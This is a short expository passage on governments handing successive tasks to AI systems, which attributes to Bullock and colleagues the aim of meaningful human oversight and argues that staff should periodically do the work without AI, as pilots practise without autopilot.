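Narrow tasks can have a broad combined effect. A government might hand an AI its tax schedules one year, then benefit claims, then police patrols, each with a sensible goal and a right to take the task back. Bullock and colleagues want institutions that maintain meaningful human oversight of such systems, but oversight requires people who can still do the work. A tax authority could have its staff draw up the schedule without the AI every few years, much as pilots practise flying without the autopilot.
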